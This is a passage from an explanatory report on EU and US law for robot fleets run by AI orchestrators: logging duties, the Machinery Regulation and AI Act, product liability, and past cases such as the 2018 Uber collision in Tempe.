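The five-year and one-year logs serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity with the annex when a national authority makes a reasoned request. They concern safety, so they don't cover ordinary production choices such as the weight of line 2's racks, the choice of robot 9 over robot 4, the approval screen or the skipped inspection. A plant could comply fully with the Regulation and still be unable to reconstruct any of its 600 assignments per shift.

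The wording is unclear on three points. The five years run from an upload, so it is unclear when they begin for an intervention that uploads nothing. Article 3 does not define "self-evolving". A system that learns while it works clearly qualifies and a laser scanner with fixed rules does not, but a person detector that its maker trained and then froze is a doubtful case. It is also unclear whether the word "exclusively" prevents an injured person from using the logs in court.

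According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives asked to postpone section 1.1.9 and the five-year log until 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies, partly because a technical standard on protection against corruption was late. The July 2026 amendment to the Regulation did not include this delay.

### When the new rules start

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by the German testing company, explains that there is no transition period allowing a choice between the old and new rules. Robots that reach the market before that date must meet the 2006 Directive, and those that reach it from then on must meet the Regulation. Countries may not block further sales of machines already lawfully on the market, so a plant may well run robots under both sets of rules for a decade.

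Until July 2026, AI used as a safety component in a machine was due to come directly under the high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved machinery to another section of the Act's Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows in a marked-up text that only a few articles of the Act still apply to AI in that section. One of them is Article 6(1), which determines whether the AI is high-risk.

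In exchange, the European Commission must add requirements for such AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by lawmakers. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. According to a memorandum to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the acts will also apply directly in Northern Ireland.

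The delegated acts could change the logging duties. They must reflect several articles of the AI Act, including Article 19, which requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation already requires logs of safety-related decisions to be kept for one year, so the Commission will have to reconcile the two periods. The acts must also reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

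An orchestrator can still come under the AI Act by another route, because it may direct people as well as robots. Annex III of the Act lists AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. An orchestrator that sends heavy racks to whichever technician has been fastest might count as high-risk, while one that sends them to the next free bench probably would not. The requirements for these high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

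### Is an orchestrator machinery or a safety component?

Software alone isn't machinery under the Machinery Regulation, which requires linked parts, at least one of which moves. But as the case of the blocked emergency exit showed, a fleet and its orchestrator could arguably count together as one machine. That machine would have a manufacturer, which could be the integrator that sells it under its own name or the plant itself, because the regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds machinery for their own use.

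Safety components may consist entirely of software. To qualify under the Regulation, software must meet all of these conditions:

- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Its supplier sells it independently.
- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

An orchestrator that only decides which rack goes first does not meet the first condition. If its supplier advertises a function that keeps escape routes clear of robots, at least that function may meet it. The procedure would then depend on whether the function uses a fixed counter or a learned model. Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and their manufacturers need an outside body to examine the design, the individual unit or the quality system.

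The AI Act uses a different test, under which a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. Recital 7 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 explains that AI intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety has no safety function. This helps suppliers of ordinary orchestrators with the first condition, but the second might still apply if a wrong assignment could itself injure someone. That is another reason to keep safety functions in the robots and to document this in the risk assessment.

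### Who answers in law

Several parties can owe duties after the same accident. Suppose robot 9 breaks a technician's leg:

| Party | Main duties in the EU | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Safe design, risk assessment, technical documents kept for at least 10 years, correction of unsafe products | Compensation for a defective robot; a recall |
| Integrator | The same duties for the whole fleet, if it counts as one machine and the integrator is its manufacturer | Compensation for a defect in the whole |
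| Plant, as employer | Safe work, suitable and maintained equipment, training | Fines or prosecution under national law; compensation |
| Whoever substantially modifies a robot | The maker's duties for the machinery affected | Compensation as if it were the maker |

The employer's duties come from other laws. The EU's 1989 Framework Directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Hiring an outside expert does not remove that duty, and neither do the workers' own safety obligations, so a plant still has that duty when the engineer on shift approved the transport. National law determines the penalties and who compensates the technician. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays, and an employee can generally sue the employer only for intentional harm.

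A plant can also unintentionally become a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation by substantially modifying a machine. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary. This protection must be either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

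| Change to robot 9 | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The engineer raises line 2's weight from 5 to 8 | No, because the robot's hazards stay the same |
| The plant raises the top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, within the maker's instructions | No, because the maker planned for it |
| The plant makes the same change against the instructions and needs new scanners and changes to the safety controller | Probably yes; braking distance grows by about 78% |
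| The plant mounts an arm on the robot and adds weight to stop it tipping over | Probably yes, unless the maker planned for the arm |

Whoever makes such a change must assess the machine's conformity and take sole responsibility for declaring it. A software change can qualify, since the definition includes modifications "by physical or digital means". Countries must set penalties for breaches of the Regulation, and these penalties may be criminal in serious cases.

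### Compensation for defective products

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product expressly includes software, so a supplier of an orchestrator can be liable as a manufacturer. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

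If robot 9's maker had sent an overnight update that shrank the protective zone, it could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe on the day of sale, because that defence doesn't cover defects caused by updates within the maker's control. The maker would owe the technician full compensation even if an engineer's mistake had contributed, although the technician's own fault could reduce the sum. Contracts can't limit the technician's rights, but they can affect claims between companies. For example, a robot maker may agree to give up its claim against a small firm whose faulty software it built into the robot.

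The Directive makes records valuable in court. Once a claimant makes a plausible case, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

Retention periods can end before the deadline to sue. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, within a general limit of ten years. If the accident happens in March 2028 and the technician sues in September 2030, the retention period for a safety log kept for one year would have ended 18 months earlier. It is unclear whether a court would treat lawful deletion like a refusal to disclose. A plant or maker would be wise to preserve all relevant records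 as soon as anyone is hurt.

The customer company can't claim compensation for the escaped batch under the Directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The company has to rely on its contract with the plant. If one of the motor controllers later injured someone, the plant could be liable as the maker of a defective component. Even a perfect decision record would not protect the plant from this liability, which doesn't depend on anyone being at fault for the missing inspection. The record could still help the plant recover money from the integrator or the supplier.

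Each country has to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people may at first have to rely on the older national rules.

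National laws will also differ in substance. Finland plans to keep makers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, whereas Germany still accepts this as a defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from a presumption. A robot maker that sells the same model in Germany and Finland could therefore win a case in Germany and lose a similar one in Finland.

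### The United States

American law has no direct counterpart to the EU's machinery logs. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general ones, such as the rule on cutting off and locking a machine's power before repairs. Employers must report a work-related death within eight hours and keep injury records for five years, but the reports and records need not explain why software sent a robot somewhere.

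An injured worker usually receives workers' compensation and in return generally can't sue the employer. Injured workers therefore tend to sue the maker or the integrator, even where the employer's settings contributed to the injury. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. For the faulty boards, the customer would again depend mainly on its contract, because many states don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses.

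### Three cases of injury

The following cases show how investigators and courts have dealt with automated machines, though none involved an AI orchestrator. A different party was liable in each case.

In 1979 Robert Williams died at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. An automated storage system there used one-ton vehicles to fetch parts from tall racks. Williams had climbed into the racks to retrieve parts by hand when one of the vehicles struck him. His family argued that the system lacked adequate protection, such as a warning sound when a vehicle approached. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million against the system's maker, a division of Litton Industries.

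The employer was liable in the case of Regina Elsea, who worked at Ajin USA, a car parts plant in Alabama. In 2016 a robot cell stopped, and she and her colleagues went in to clear the fault without locking out the power. The machine restarted and crushed her. OSHA investigated, and federal prosecutors charged the company with wilfully breaking the lockout rule. Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020, and the court fined it $500,000, put it on probation for three years and ordered it to pay $1 million to her estate. The central question was whether the plant had enforced its lockout procedure, and answering it required no knowledge of the robot's reasoning.

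The best example of investigators reconstructing a software decision is a road collision. In 2018 an Uber test car, under automated control with a safety operator at the wheel, killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, used the car's logs to trace what the software had calculated. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

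The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Although the logs recorded in detail how the software failed, the only criminal conviction was that of the operator supervising it. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.
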